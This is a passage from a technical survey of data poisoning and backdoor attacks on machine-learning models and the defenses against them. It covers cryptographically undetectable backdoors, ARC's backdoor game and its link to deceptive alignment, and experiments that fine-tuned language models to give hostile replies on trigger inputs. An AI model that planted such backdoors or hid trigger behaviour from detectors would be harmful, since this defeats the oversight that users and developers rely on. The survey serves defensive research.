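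Part of this apparent barrier has since been removed. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's in every direction, has the short certificates that fast methods need. Many researchers had suspected that some did not. Fast methods can therefore achieve an error below √η on any such distribution, although there is evidence that an error of η^(1−1/t) requires a number of examples that grows like n to a power proportional to t. This doesn't contradict Hopkins and Li, because their hard cases have bounded moments only up to some fixed order, whereas a sub-Gaussian distribution has bounds on all its moments.

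Evidence from restricted classes of algorithms can also be misleading. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) describes data in which some points lie on a hidden line, but many low moments are exactly the same as they would be without it. Tests based on low-degree polynomials, whose limits resemble those of statistical queries, fail on these data, but a simple algorithm succeeds by checking small groups of points for near-exact linear relations. A similar check might detect poison made of many near-copies of one example.

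### Do deep networks meet the premises?

The factor-of-two gap for Gaussians exists only because a defender with unlimited computing power can exploit their exact shape. For sub-Gaussian data with the same spread in every direction, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* shows that no method, fast or slow, can guarantee an error below the order of η√log(1/η), even in one dimension. If representations are only roughly Gaussian, extra computing power may not reduce the defender's error.

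Tests on real representations are scarce. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tried robust estimators on representations from language, image and word models. In the image test, the clean points were ResNet-50 representations of cats and the outliers were representations of dogs. In a corrupted-data test that varied the number of examples, only two estimators clearly beat the ordinary average, even with far more examples than dimensions. At 10% corruption, those two came close to the average of the clean points alone. Since some practical methods succeeded, a computational barrier cannot explain why the others failed. More likely, their assumptions did not fit the data. The dog images were not chosen to fool the estimators, however, so the experiment shows little about an adaptive attacker.

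An attacker who controls only training data would also struggle to build the hard cases. The constructions place points freely in the space where the estimator works, but a poisoner submits images, which are turned into representations by a network trained partly on the poison. The larger gaps also require particular clean data, such as a cloud that is thin in one direction or has heavy tails, and the attacker cannot choose the clean data. In the one case where the clean data are an ordinary Gaussian, the attacker must delete examples and gains about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to explain a filter that misses most of the poison. Separately, filters that look for outliers work only if the poison stands apart from the clean examples.

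A more general objection is that this style of argument is not specific to contamination, because it also implies that learning from clean data is hard. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use the same hidden direction to show that statistical query algorithms cannot quickly learn mixtures of many Gaussians, even with no attacker. Their clusters are thin, parallel "pancakes" that hardly overlap. A small number of examples contains enough information to learn the mixture, but the computation these algorithms need grows like n to a power proportional to the number of clusters.

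They also cite hardness results for learning intersections of halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A network with one hidden layer can compute such an intersection, so even small networks are hard to learn from clean data in the worst case. But training usually works on real data, which evidently lack whatever makes the worst cases hard. A defender might hope that lightly poisoned real data lack it too.

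Success on clean data doesn't guarantee success against an attacker, because nobody selected the clean data for difficulty, whereas a poisoner can search for examples that turn an easy dataset into a hard one. The search may even take little computation. A poisoner needs only a random direction and a supply of points drawn from A to produce a hidden-direction dataset, while the defender may need exponential time to find the direction.

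This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the attacker can do much damage. The attacker still has to start from the defender's clean data and change only a fraction η of the examples. For the known constructions, this means that either the error is very small or the clean data were already awkward.

### Fast methods that work on well-behaved data

Assumptions about the clean data make fast, provable defenses possible. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) proves that one such defense recovers weights close to the true ones for a class of networks with a single hidden layer. The algorithm resembles gradient descent but replaces part of the gradient with a fixed matrix. The attacker may change numerical labels by a bounded amount but cannot change the inputs, whose distribution must be symmetric around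 zero.

The guarantee can still be narrow. For a single unit with Gaussian inputs, where each of the n input coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, their formula implies that the share of labels under attack must stay below about 1/√n. That is 1.8% for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker replace both inputs and labels. The method needs a reference sample of clean, unlabeled inputs. It searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average is small over the reference sample but large over the training data. It then removes the training points where the polynomial is largest, with a cutoff chosen so that few of the removed points are clean, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. Finally, it fits a polynomial to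 the remaining labeled data and classifies new inputs by that polynomial's sign.

Without the filtering, a single distant point could ruin the fit, because a polynomial can take enormous values far from the center. Some poisoned points survive the filter, but each can do only about as much harm as a wrong label. If low-degree polynomials approximate the true labeling well, the final error is at most 2η plus a small term, which matches the best guarantee for firm answers under nasty noise.

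With a stronger condition on the polynomials, the method tolerates heavy contamination, where the attacker adds more examples than there are clean ones. The error is at most the number of mistakes the best model in the class makes on the whole contaminated dataset, divided by the number of clean examples, plus a small term. Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and the attacker adds 15,000. If the best model gets 1,000 of the 25,000 wrong, the guarantee is about 10% error. Added examples that agree with the best model do not raise the bound, however strange their inputs. If the attacker adds enough mislabeled examples that the best model gets 10,000 or more wrong, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two.

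These results require the clean inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Some assumption like this is probably unavoidable, because Klivans and colleagues cite strong evidence that learning even a halfspace from adversarially mislabeled data is computationally hard when the inputs can follow any distribution. Running time is another obstacle for images, because a degree-4 polynomial in 3,072 variables has trillions of coefficients. A defender would have to work with representations that have far fewer dimensions and check that they are well behaved. Like the earlier bounds on overall error, the guarantee does not rule out a backdoor.

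## Whether poisoned data can install a cryptographically hidden backdoor

The bounds so far concern errors on ordinary inputs, so none of them shows that a backdoor is hard to find. However, cryptographers have designed backdoors and proved that no fast algorithm can detect them, even with access to every weight in the network, unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. If a data poisoner could plant such a backdoor, a computational bound would explain why defenses fail. But these theorems assume that the attacker trains the model or chooses its weights, and a data poisoner does neither.

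### Backdoors planted by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets them slightly alter any loan application so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no fast algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

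One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The contractor builds a signature check into the network, and a valid signature hidden in the input activates the backdoor. Assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no fast algorithm that only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check but can't produce a valid signature.

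Another construction hides the backdoor even from a detector that sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and fixed, random first-layer weights. The contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving hard lattice problems, which are closely related to the hidden-direction problems behind the statistical query bounds. This backdoor is easier for others to reuse because its trigger is a fixed vector added to the input. Anyone who has one triggered input and its original can subtract them to find the vector, then add it to any other input.

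*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of tampering to deeper networks, with a guarantee of undetectability that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs into m outputs. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range. The trainer picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the network's output. The data and the rest of the training are the same as in honest training.

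Unlimited computing power hardly helps the detector because honestly trained networks of this kind also have such vectors. The trainer knows one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can quickly find one that works nearly as well. The tampering leaves a faint trace in the sum of the squares of the first layer's weights. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this sum is about 1,000,000 in an honest network, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no test has a greater advantage over guessing than checking this sum. Their backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the network, which is different from sending every triggered image to a chosen class.

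*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) considers triggers that make a classifier assign images to a class the attacker chose. The attacker distributes a pretrained image classifier through a public repository and controls every weight. The detector receives either a backdoored model or a clean one, with equal probability, and must decide which it is. It is given all the weights and the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

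Choudhary and colleagues' theorem assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that high-dimensional data vary too much along one unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates, is computationally hard. If so, any fast detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the network's layers get wider. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly, so it gives no bound on that advantage for a network of a particular size. They acknowledge that this is weaker than the guarantee for signature-based backdoors. The theorem also uses specially made clean models for comparison, produced by adding random noise to the weights of a benign network.

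In the random-number construction, the attacker tampers with the random numbers but not the data. A data poisoner has nearly the opposite powers, corrupting the data while the defender runs the code and draws the random numbers. None of these theorems therefore applies to a defender who trains a network from scratch. A defender who starts from a downloaded network also has to worry about whoever trained it, and inspecting their own training data won't reveal a backdoor already in the weights.

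Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would be a poor way to plant an undetectable backdoor, because filters based on a network's representations had been good at finding poisoned data. They did not prove this, and attackers have since broken many such filters.

### When the attacker chooses the function

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, leave training out altogether and describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

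1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

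If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess, because the two functions could swap roles.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a quantity of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For a class with a VC dimension of ten million, the defender can therefore win reliably only if the two functions differ on far fewer than one input in ten million. The defender adapts the voting procedure of Hanneke and colleagues, training many models on small samples labeled by the suspect function and flagging the input if most of the models give a different output from that function.

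Whether a fast defense exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with a fast PAC learner also has a fast defense, and that some classes have a fast defense but no fast PAC learner. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no fast defense exists. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs have the same size and behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart.

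These researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, explains that the outputs of the two circuits in the proof differ only on the trigger. It also mentions a data poisoning variant of the game, in which the original function has to be learned from a dataset and the attacker may alter a fraction of the data. The impossibility proof does not automatically carry over to this variant, because a poisoner cannot write an obfuscated program directly into the weights.

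### Why installing a trigger rule means learning it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference matters a great deal because an attacker who plants a backdoor through data relies on training to learn from examples which inputs should activate it. If training can learn this, a defender with the same kind of examples can too.

The trigger rule is a function V that equals 1 on inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 on all others. The rule might check for a particular word or a writing style. A test B determines whether the backdoor fired on an input x, for example by comparing the model's reply with the attacker's chosen reply. The attacker has installed V if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely fires on anything else. Both kinds of error count because a model that gives the attacker's reply to every input would have a perfect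 attack success rate without having learned any rule.

Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if the only thing it receives that depends on V is a sample S of labeled pairs (x, V(x)), with each x drawn independently from a distribution D. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance to make triggers common, but has to measure the backdoor's success on inputs from the same D.

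A backdoor of this kind would have cryptographic asymmetry if two conditions held. First, a fast poisoning-based procedure could reliably install V from a polynomial number of examples, with both error rates at most some constant ε < 1/2. Second, every fast defender, also given a polynomial number of labeled examples, would have only a negligible chance of producing a rule that agrees with V on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs.

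Lemma 1 turns the training procedure into a learner. Train on S, then use B to check whether the resulting model fires on a new input:

*h(x) = B(Train(S), x)*

The function h is the learned rule. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then h makes exactly the same mistakes, so

*Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].*

Suppose half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the rest. Then h is wrong on 6% of inputs. Overall error is less informative when triggers are rare. If 0.3% of inputs are triggers, a defender who always answers "no trigger" is wrong only 0.3% of the time. The lemma is still informative then, because h has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate as the attacker's model.

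Corollary 1 follows quickly. If the attacker can install V, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and recover V just as accurately. If no fast algorithm can learn V, no fast poisoning-based procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be a fast learner for V. Cryptographic asymmetry between attacker and defender is therefore impossible. Because the lemma compares the defender with the attacker, it also avoids the uselessly large sample sizes that a VC-dimension bound would require.

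A secret key does not help the attacker if the model doesn't consult an outside service, because the key must then be in the input or the weights. If it is in the input at run time, such as in a system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and Lemma 1 applies. The result also covers poisoned preference data, where an attacker corrupts people's ratings of a language model's replies, as long as a fast algorithm could compute that data from a labeled sample.

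### Two secret keys in four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile reply whenever an input satisfied the trigger rule. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model on an equal number of labeled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was a trigger.

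In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both rules multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and divide by 1,024. An input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the learnable rule, one secret position has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is an instance of learning with rounding, a problem cryptographers use because they believe it is hard when the lists are long enough. Half of all inputs are triggers under either rule, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

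The table shows the range across the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models partly memorized the examples of the hard rule but did not generalize to new inputs. Llama, for example, gave the hostile reply to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers. With the learnable rule, both the attacker and the defender improved as the data grew. Both were near chance with 10 triggers, and with 1,000 the attacker reached 68–83% and the defender 67–79%. Both rules have a secret key, so having one was not enough to make a rule hard to recover.

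Lists of 16 numbers are too short for full cryptographic strength. Gradient descent fails to learn the hard rule for much the same reason that statistical query algorithms fail on some problems, and a specialized algorithm might still recover the weights. Such an algorithm wouldn't help the attacker, who has to install the rule with ordinary training.

In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error down to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last. The typical requirements were the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

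In a harder version of this test, the defender did not have the true labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing tool for guessing a model's trigger strings, to find likely triggers, and took the labels from the backdoored model's own replies. With one or two trigger strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

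Three backdoors from earlier research gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules hard to learn from labeled examples.

### What the reduction leaves open

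Kaneko's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments. The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions, so whether the definitions describe real attacks is a bigger concern than an error in the proof.

The theorem assumes that the attacker uses labels alone. An attacker who optimizes the poisoned inputs against a secret can also pass information through the inputs, and many clean-label attacks optimize their inputs. A CIFAR-10 image can hold more than 24,000 bits, while the hard rule's key in the experiment with lists of numbers has only 160. Ordinary training would still have to learn to read the key and use it, which seems unlikely. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic hardness this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem also requires training and attack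 inputs to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model on a faint version of the trigger and later uses a stronger one.

Reconstruction also has limited use for a defender. In the proof, the reconstructed rule is another backdoored model, which can sort inputs into triggers and non-triggers but need not reveal what the trigger looks like. A defender who has the attacked model and knows the attacker's chosen reply could sort inputs by running that model, without any labeled triggers. A defender who can recognize triggers may also be unable to produce them, just as someone who can check a digital signature may be unable to forge one. Lemma 1 doesn't rule out poisoned data that teach a network to check signatures, although this would probably be hard to learn from examples with ordinary training.

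The theorem also doesn't cover detecting that a model has a backdoor or removing it, so whether poisoning can plant an undetectable backdoor remains open. It doesn't settle the data-poisoning variant of Christiano and colleagues' game either. In that variant, the defender has a single suspect input and no labeled triggers.

The need for labeled triggers is the most important limit for a defender who wants to clean a training set. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate testing of the model or from an investigation after an attack. In the earlier example of 150 poisoned images among 50,000, the defender has all 150 but doesn't know which they are. A defender who did know could delete them and retrain without reconstructing the rule. A filter has to find them without labels, and Kaneko's result doesn't guarantee that it can. If the attacker used only labels and the backdoor works,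 its trigger rule cannot be cryptographically hard to learn, so that can't be why a filter failed. The filter may still have failed because the poisoned images look too much like clean ones.

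## When a backdoor trigger looks like an ordinary feature

A model with a backdoor has to classify clean images correctly and also give the attacker's label to images with the trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure how much a learning problem allows a model's answers on triggered images to change without affecting its answers on clean ones. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when this amount is greater than zero.

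The setting has two labels, and one of the available models labels all clean data correctly. The attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, relabels them with the other label and puts them in the training set. The learner uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), so it returns a model with no training mistakes if one exists. The attack succeeds if some model fits the poisoned training set without mistakes and the learner's model gives the attacker's label to nearly all new triggered examples, however much clean data the learner has collected.

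Memorization capacity is defined using sets of inputs that have zero probability in clean data. It is the largest number of such sets, without overlaps, that the available models can label in every possible combination, with one label per set, while still labeling clean data correctly. The capacity is at most the VC dimension. For a backdoor, only the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce count.

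### A trigger in two dimensions

Suppose the clean inputs are the points (1, 0), labeled +, and (−1, 0), labeled −. A classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Classifying the clean data correctly requires w₁ to be positive but places no restriction on w₂, because x₂ is 0 at both points.

The trigger adds 0.5 to the vertical coordinate. The attacker moves a negative point to (−1, 0.5) and labels it +. The weights (1, 4) fit all three points, scoring the two clean points 1 and −1 and the poisoned point −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1. The weights (1, 0) fit the clean points equally well but score the poisoned point −1. A model can therefore assign either label to the triggered point without misclassifying a clean point, so the memorization capacity is 1.

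In this example, a single poisoned point is enough to plant the backdoor, even among a million clean ones. ERM has to fit that point because some model can fit it along with the clean data, and every model that fits it also labels all other triggered negatives as positive.

Manoj and Blum prove the same for any problem with nonzero capacity. The attacker needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs that the backdoor may miss, and δ is the chance that the attack fails. The formula does not include the size of the clean set, which fits the reports that backdooring a language model takes a roughly constant number of poisoned examples. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

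The formula gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack to succeed, but an attacker may need far fewer. For a network with a VC dimension of ten million, that number exceeds the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. So although the formula explains why the number of poisoned examples need not grow with the clean data, it doesn't explain why 150 images are enough.

Manoj and Blum prove that the attack cannot succeed if the capacity is zero. In that case, either triggered inputs already occur in clean data, so mislabeling them lowers clean accuracy, or no available model can relabel them without making other mistakes. Linear classifiers have zero capacity when the clean data fill a solid region around the boundary, because any tilt of the boundary then mislabels some clean points. When the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, the capacity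 of linear classifiers is at least n − s.

Capacity can be above zero even when the data has no gaps. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the true label switches once, and the learner's models can switch up to 11 times. Matching the true label uses one switch, and relabeling an isolated point takes two, so the capacity is at least five. Image classifiers probably can't reach zero capacity, because deep networks are very flexible and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

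The attacker may not need to know the data. For linear classifiers, a random direction works as a trigger if the space has many more dimensions than the s dimensions the clean data use. Manoj and Blum require on the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ² dimensions, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean point. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) reduces this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ².

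This argument applies to learners that use ERM over the full set of models, and a more restricted learner can avoid learning the backdoor. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the weights have length at most 1 and a training point counts as fit only if it scores at least 1 on the correct side. Fitting the clean points then requires w₁ ≥ 1, so the only weights that fit them are (1, 0), which ignore the vertical coordinate and therefore the trigger. Fitting the poisoned point as well would require w₂ ≥ 4 and a length of at least √17, or about 4.1. If the learner minimizes the number of points that miss the required score, it chooses (1, 0) as long as clean points outnumber poisoned ones.

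The minimum score is necessary because the learner could otherwise shrink (1, 4) to (0.1, 0.4), which has a length of only 0.41 and gives the same answers.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Moving a point by a distance r changes its score by at most r times the length of the weight vector. The trigger has to move the score from −1 to 1, so the weight vector's length must be at least 2/r. Manoj and Blum show that if triggers are no longer than γ and the weight vector is no longer than 1/γ, no allowed classifier can fit a training set with enough poisoned examples. The failure to fit shows that something is wrong, but not which examples are responsible. This protection covers only short triggers, and a patch on a photograph can easily be longer than γ.

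### When learning robustly requires a filter

Many defenses try to delete the poison and then train normally. Manoj and Blum asked whether a learner could skip the deletion and still be safe. They call a model robust if it correctly labels an example and every version of it with an allowed trigger. The filtering problem is to delete enough poison that training for robustness on the remaining data produces a robust model. The learning problem is to produce a robust model from the poisoned data by any method.

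A solution to either problem, filtering out poisoned examples or training a robust model, provably yields a solution to the other. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset that some model can fit robustly, then fitting that dataset robustly gives a robust model. In the other direction, a robust model gives poisoned examples their true labels, so the examples to delete are those whose labels in the dataset differ from the model's.

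The proof assumes that the learner knows the complete list of allowed triggers and has plenty of clean examples, and that the robust version of the learning problem has a finite VC dimension. It can turn a filter into a learner if the poisoning rate is at most one third, and a learner into a filter if the rate is at most one sixth and the learner tolerates twice the actual rate. The two problems are also computationally equivalent if a fast algorithm can minimize the robust error on a training set. Such algorithms exist for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers, but the theory offers none for deep networks.

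The equivalence also requires robustness to every trigger on the list. A learner that resists only the trigger the attacker used does not necessarily contain a hidden filter.

In the two-dimensional example, adding the trigger to the clean point (−1, 0) produces the poisoned point (−1, 0.5), which has the opposite label, so no model can be robust on the clean point and also fit the poisoned one. Training for robustness on a poisoned dataset therefore leaves unavoidable errors, which Manoj and Blum propose using to detect the poisoning. In their test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the robust training error rose with the share of poisoned examples.

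A rise in the lowest achievable error reveals poisoning only when there is a substantial amount of it. Putting 150 bad images among 50,000 raises that error by at most 0.3 percentage points, which a defender would hardly notice unless the network could otherwise fit the data almost perfectly.

### Hats and tennis balls

Nobody can list every change to a photograph that preserves its true label. Adding a small sticker or a hat to a photograph of a dog, for example, does not change the true label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a rare natural feature.

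The argument starts from the fact that robust statistics relies on a description of the clean data, for instance that its tails are no thicker than a Gaussian's. Almost no such description exists for photographs. This is hard to dispute, but a defender can know something useful without a full description, for example that cameras do not produce the same red square in the same corner of 150 unrelated photographs.

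Khaddaj and colleagues then show that a trigger can look natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They left the labels unchanged, which makes this clean-label poisoning. Models trained on the result leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, but the researchers suggest that better editing could make them look genuine even to a person.

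A trigger can also exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on clean ImageNet data predict "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, earlier researchers found that adding antlers to other pictures makes a "deer" prediction more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from such cases that finding a planted trigger is the same task as finding any other feature, so a defender has to specify in advance what distinguishes a trigger from other features.

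Khaddaj and colleagues give examples but don't prove a formal impossibility theorem. They specify no class of clean distributions and no poisoning rate at which detection must fail. But one could turn the hat example into a small theorem. Suppose that in one world 3% of cat pictures naturally include hats, while in another none do and an attacker adds perfectly realistic hats to 3% of them. The training sets look the same in both worlds, so any detector that sees only the training set flags the hats with the same probability q. Its chance of a false alarm in the first world is q, and its chance of missing the attack in the second is 1 − q. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

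Like the Kearns–Li proof, this argument uses two explanations that fit the same data. Its strength in practice depends on whether both are believable. A natural origin is believable for cats in hats but not for identical black squares. The argument is therefore strong against a detector that claims to find every possible trigger, but weak against one that looks for a particular kind.

The tennis ball example is less relevant to poisoning than the hat example because it shows that clean data can leave a model open to manipulation, which is a different problem from failing to find planted examples. Deleting every tennis ball photograph would remove the weakness, but the model could then no longer recognize tennis balls. A defender who wants to keep useful features and remove planted ones still has to know where each feature came from.

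Information from outside the training set can help a defender tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature, and the argument does not cover defenders who have it. Suppose 150 of the 5,000 cats (3%) in a dataset like CIFAR-10 wear hats, and the defender also has 200 trusted cat pictures from the same source. If the hats were natural, about six of the trusted pictures should include one, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence of tampering.

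But the defender doesn't know to look for hats and might have to check 10,000 features. If all of them were natural and equally common, about 23 would be missing from the 200 trusted pictures by chance and raise false alarms. With 400 trusted pictures, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.05, so a modest trusted sample can be enough to avoid most of them. It is harder to list the features and to make sure that the trusted pictures come from the same source. If they came from a cat shelter, for example, the absence of hats would mean little.

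Records of where the pictures came from could also distinguish a fashion from an attack. Cats in hats from hundreds of unrelated photographers suggest a fashion, while 150 from one new account suggest an attack. But an attacker can spread the uploads over many accounts and months, and datasets collected from the web often lack reliable records. Defenders with neither kind of information have to rely on an assumption.

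### Looking for the strongest feature

Filters commonly assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in a network's representations, and other defenses assume that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one example with that feature changes the trained model.

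Suppose we train many models on random subsets of the training images and group the models by k, the number of images in the subset that have a given feature. For each k, we average the models' outputs on images that have the feature but were not in the subset, where the output is the model's score for the label in the dataset minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's strength at k is the increase in this average when k goes up by one. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because images of it quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, whereas one more image with grass in it changes little.

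The formal assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some positive gap, than every other feature that occurs in the same number of training images. This must hold when a random subset contains the expected number of poisoned images.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the purpose of a backdoor. A model trained on all the poison should give triggered images the attacker's label, but one trained without poison should not, so the output has to rise steeply at some point as poison is added. A natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and they see no reason for a defense to flag the planted one first.

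This justification has two gaps. It shows that the output rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, but the assumption requires a steep rise at one particular number. It also treats a strong natural feature as equivalent to a backdoor, even though a defender would usually want to keep the natural feature.

To measure the strength of every feature at once, they use datamodels, an existing method for predicting a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. A datamodel for an image has one weight for every training example, and the sum of the weights of the examples in a subset approximates the model's output on that image after training on that subset. For CIFAR-10, this gives a 50,000 by 50,000 table of weights. For each image with a given feature, they take the average weight of the examples that share the feature and subtract the average weight of those that don't.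 The feature's estimated strength is the average of these differences over all images with the feature.

Finding the strongest feature of a given size now means choosing the set of examples for which the entries where their rows and columns meet in a slightly adjusted table have the largest sum. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this set is exactly the images with the trigger if the trigger is stronger than other features by a large enough margin compared with the datamodels' errors.

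This search problem is NP-hard in general, and a commercial solver took days on a simplified version of a single case. The paper uses local search instead. The search starts with a random set and repeatedly swaps one example in the set for one outside it, choosing the swap that most increases the total, until no swap increases it. Because the defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, the paper tries ten set sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each. It scores each image by how often it appears in the resulting sets, giving small sets more weight, and usually deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

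They tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings and trained 100,000 small networks for each. The four dirty-label settings combine two triggers with two poisoning rates. The other four are clean-label. In settings 5 and 6, the attacker distorts the images to make their ordinary features less useful and then adds the trigger, while in settings 7 and 8 the attacker only adds the trigger.

The detection columns give the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. "Poison known" means that Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the strengths using the true list of poisoned images, to test the assumption. The other columns give accuracy on test images with the trigger, where a low figure means the attack works. The last column is for a rival defense from *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense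 Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021).

| Setting and poisoning rate | Detection, poison known | Detection, local search | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, strongest feature | Accuracy, incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 60.9% | 92.3% | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 49.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
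| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| 7. Clean-label, 5% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 71.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| 8. Clean-label, 10% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% |

The assumption held in seven settings and failed in setting 2, where the AUROC was 60.9%. Each model had trained on a random half of the data, which at a 5% poisoning rate contains about 1,250 poisoned images. With that many, the model had already learned the backdoor so well that one more poisoned image made no difference, and the backdoor's strength by this definition was zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, which contain about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The local search result for setting 2 uses these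 smaller subsets.

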